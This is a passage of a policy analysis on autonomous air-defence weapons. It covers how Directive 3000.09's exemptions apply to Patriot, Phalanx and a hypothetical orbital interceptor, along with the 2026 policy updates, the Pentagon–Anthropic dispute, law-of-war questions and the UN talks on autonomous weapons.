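The table applies the exemption to two existing weapons in automatic mode and to a hypothetical orbital interceptor that would fire unless somebody stopped it. The Pentagon has not published its own classification of any of them.

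| | Patriot | Phalanx | Interceptor in orbit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Can an operator intervene?** | Yes, by override or abort | Yes, with a hold-fire control, but in about five seconds | Only if the design allows enough time |
| **Materiel target?** | Missiles, and probably crewed aircraft | Missiles, and probably crewed aircraft | Missiles |
| **Sudden or mass attack?** | Yes for a missile or a raid, doubtful for a lone aircraft | Yes | Yes |
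| **Local defence of people?** | Yes at an air base, less clearly for a city | Yes, the crew of the ship | Doubtful |
| **Senior review?** | Not for the exempt uses | No | Probably |

Phalanx fits the exemption most closely, although supervision is the weak point. The definition requires an operator to be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and the second burst that hit the *Iwo Jima* in 1989 left very little chance to do so. But the definition concerns the system's design, so a hold-fire control may satisfy it even when nobody could use the control in time.

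Patriot's exemption depends on how a unit uses it. The directive makes the commanders of American operations in each region responsible for keeping a weapon within its exempt uses unless senior officials have approved others. On a strict reading, a commander who left Patriot in automatic mode against aircraft during a week of ordinary traffic would need that approval, because there would be no sudden or mass attack to stop. Patriot and Phalanx entered service decades before the directive, so a modification would be the most likely reason for a review.

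The word "local" makes the exemption hard to apply to the orbital interceptor. The exemption lets a weapon be far from the installation it protects, but it would have to be read very broadly to cover an interceptor that destroys a missile over Asia to defend a whole continent. In the boost phase, it may not even be possible to tell from sensor data which installation is under threat. The Pentagon could avoid the question by having an operator select every target, but only if the weapon had no automatic mode, and Golden Dome's managers want to be able to raise its level of automation. A senior review or a waiver therefore looks necessary, but nothing in the directive would stop the three officials from approving the weapon.

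### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. (The Pentagon has used the Department of War as a second name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, making the deadline 3 September. The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the latest public text. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

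The memorandum gives only general guidance for the update. The directive must respect the chain of command, and AI must be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so having a person on the loop could satisfy that requirement.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter in the American military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The chapter covers "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". In automatic mode, Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously. The official's statement can be accurate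 only if Phalanx's older, rule-based software does not count as AI, and the directive's definitions do not distinguish between the two.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has also shortened the approval process for weapons against drones. A memo he signed on 28 September requires lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and bars the services from repeating a safety review unless something material has changed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo does not change the rules on using the weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November. Delay can lead to deaths, as it did at Tower 22. But a review finished for one base may miss a problem at another that shares its airspace with airliners.

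In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. The findings are still a poor sign for the directive, which relies on monitoring to discover when a weapon needs more testing.

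### What the Anthropic dispute changed

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of these uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It opposed the first on principle and thought AI was not yet reliable enough for the second. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws.

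In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The company said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not for use against an American company that openly built in safety limits. The Pentagon worried that a restricted machine would not fire at the right target, while Anthropic worried that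 an unreliable one would attack the wrong target.

Neither NSPM-11 nor the appeals court's ruling in the dispute changed how much human judgement or approval a weapon needs. The memorandum does order agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. A supplier's refusal is now a weaker check on autonomous weapons, so limits on them depend more on the directive and on the officials who apply it.

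It is also unclear what Anthropic's restriction would have meant for air defence. The directive does not define "fully autonomous", and its broader "autonomous" category includes Patriot in automatic mode. There is no public evidence that Patriot, Aegis or Phalanx uses Claude to select targets.

### The law of war and a mode chosen in advance

The law of war applies whatever the directive allows. Distinction means that forces may attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These rules also cover defensive fire. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the subject, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in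 offence or in defence". The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but they accept the basic rules as customary law.

These rules protect civilians, but they generally don't protect forces from friendly fire. The shootdowns of the Tornado in 2003 and the Navy jet in 2024 did not breach the principle of distinction, although the directive would count both as unintended engagements. The rules do protect the airliners, which were civilian, and international aviation law also protects them outside an armed conflict.

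An incoming missile is an easy case for distinction. The hard part is that in automatic mode nobody may examine the individual track, so a commander has to judge beforehand what will be in the sky while the mode is on. If $\lambda$ is the number of airliners that pass each hour, $T$ the number of hours in automatic mode and $m$ the share of airliners that the computer mislabels, the expected number of false targets is

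$$E = \lambda T m$$

Suppose that 12 airliners pass each hour and the computer mislabels one in 1,000 as a target. One six-hour night would produce 0.07 false targets on average, and 30 days of operation around the clock would produce 8.6. A supervisor who caught 80% of them would reduce the 30-day figure to 1.7. A commander expecting a heavy raid might justify the risk for one night but could hardly justify it for a month, even though the equipment and its settings are the same.

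Lawyers disagree about when the attack takes place. If it begins when the commander switches the mode on, one careful decision could cover every launch that follows, provided conditions stay as predicted, so this view depends heavily on the forecast. If each launch is a separate attack, somebody has to be able to apply the rules to each one, and five seconds may be too short. Some last-ditch defences could then be impossible to use lawfully unless lawyers accept that the earlier decision still applies.

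On either view, most of the feasible precautions come before the launch. A commander can close the airspace, exclude an air route from automatic fire, get the flight schedule, or return to semi-automatic mode once the raid is over. In Tehran in January 2020, closing the airspace would have protected Flight 752 far better than giving the operator ten more seconds to think. But the duty to call off an attack continues, so a commander who learns that an airliner is approaching cannot rely on a decision made earlier in the day.

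Questions of proportionality mostly concern harm to civilians on the enemy's side. Lawyers agree less on how to count harm from falling debris to the defender's own population, or to an ally's, as in Bahrain in 2026. The defender does at least have a duty to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as it can.

### Defensive systems in the UN talks

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

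A broad definition would bring many missile defences under the new rules. In 2025 the working draft of the treaty's expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. On its face, that covers Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode. The draft did not appear to contain a general exemption for defensive weapons, but most short-range defences already observe its limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation.

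Some governments would exclude existing defences by defining autonomous weapons more narrowly. China proposed in 2018 that the term should apply only to weapons with five features, including being impossible to stop once started. That definition would exclude every system with an abort or hold-fire control, and designers could exclude nearly any other weapon by adding an off switch. A group of European countries, including France and Germany, suggested in 2022 banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest, including supervised defences.

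The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. The campaign Stop Killer Robots holds a similar position but would also ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Under either proposal, a gun that shoots at missiles would probably remain legal with restrictions. Weapons that fire at crewed aircraft are harder to classify, because they target an object with people inside.

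Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. News coverage focused on whether it should be binding, so it is less clear how the agreed elements treat air defence. Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the conference to start negotiating a binding agreement, and about 100 countries favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

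The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution, approved in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Some observers want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention, where the consensus rule would not apply, but the countries that make and use most of these defences could stay away.

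### Has air defence made nominal control normal?

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but the phrase has no agreed definition. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that air defence has already weakened such control. They considered control meaningful only if operators understand how the system makes its choices, know enough about the situation and can question the machine. They studied air defence systems in service and shootdowns of the wrong aircraft, and concluded that automation had left operators with a small but impossibly difficult job. They argued that because militaries had accepted this for decades, it had become an unspoken standard for adequate control.

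The cases, Hawley's findings on Patriot crews and the experiments on vigilance all support the first part of the argument well. But in all three of the airliner shootdowns in the study, people decided to fire after poor information, some of it supplied by machines, misled them. The cases therefore show that a person can make the decision to fire without exercising meaningful judgement, but they cannot show whether automatic fire would have been better or worse.

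It is harder to prove that air defence has silently set a standard for other weapons. Directive 3000.09 exempts the kinds of defence that were already in service when the Pentagon first wrote it. This could mean that practice shaped the rule or, more simply, that officials looked at those systems and found the risk acceptable. Showing that air defence has lowered standards for other weapons would require evidence of officials citing it as a precedent for, say, a drone that hunts vehicles. The new targeting doctrine moves towards human monitoring, but the reasons given in its published extracts are the speed of war and rivals' progress.

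Supporters of these systems reply that the systems are a poor guide to autonomous weapons in general. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, has written that at least 30 countries use supervised autonomous weapons for defence. These weapons mostly fire at missiles during an attack, near the place they protect, and a person who had to approve each shot might act too late to save anyone.

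The evidence that interceptors save lives is strong, but it is weaker for automatic fire. Iron Dome's crews, for example, say they approve the shots, so its record supports fast calculation by machines with a person still in the loop. Nobody has published a comparison of interceptions in automatic and semi-automatic modes, so the case for automatic fire rests mainly on calculations of how little time there is to respond. That argument is much less convincing for a single aircraft that a crew has been tracking for minutes.

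Geographic limits also differ greatly between systems. A gun with a range of 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometres. A missile battery with a range of 100 km covers more than 31,000 square kilometres, over 4,000 times as much. In 2003, the area around the Patriot batteries was full of allied aircraft. An interceptor in orbit would engage a narrow class of targets and have a short flight, but the area within its reach would circle the Earth about every 90 minutes.
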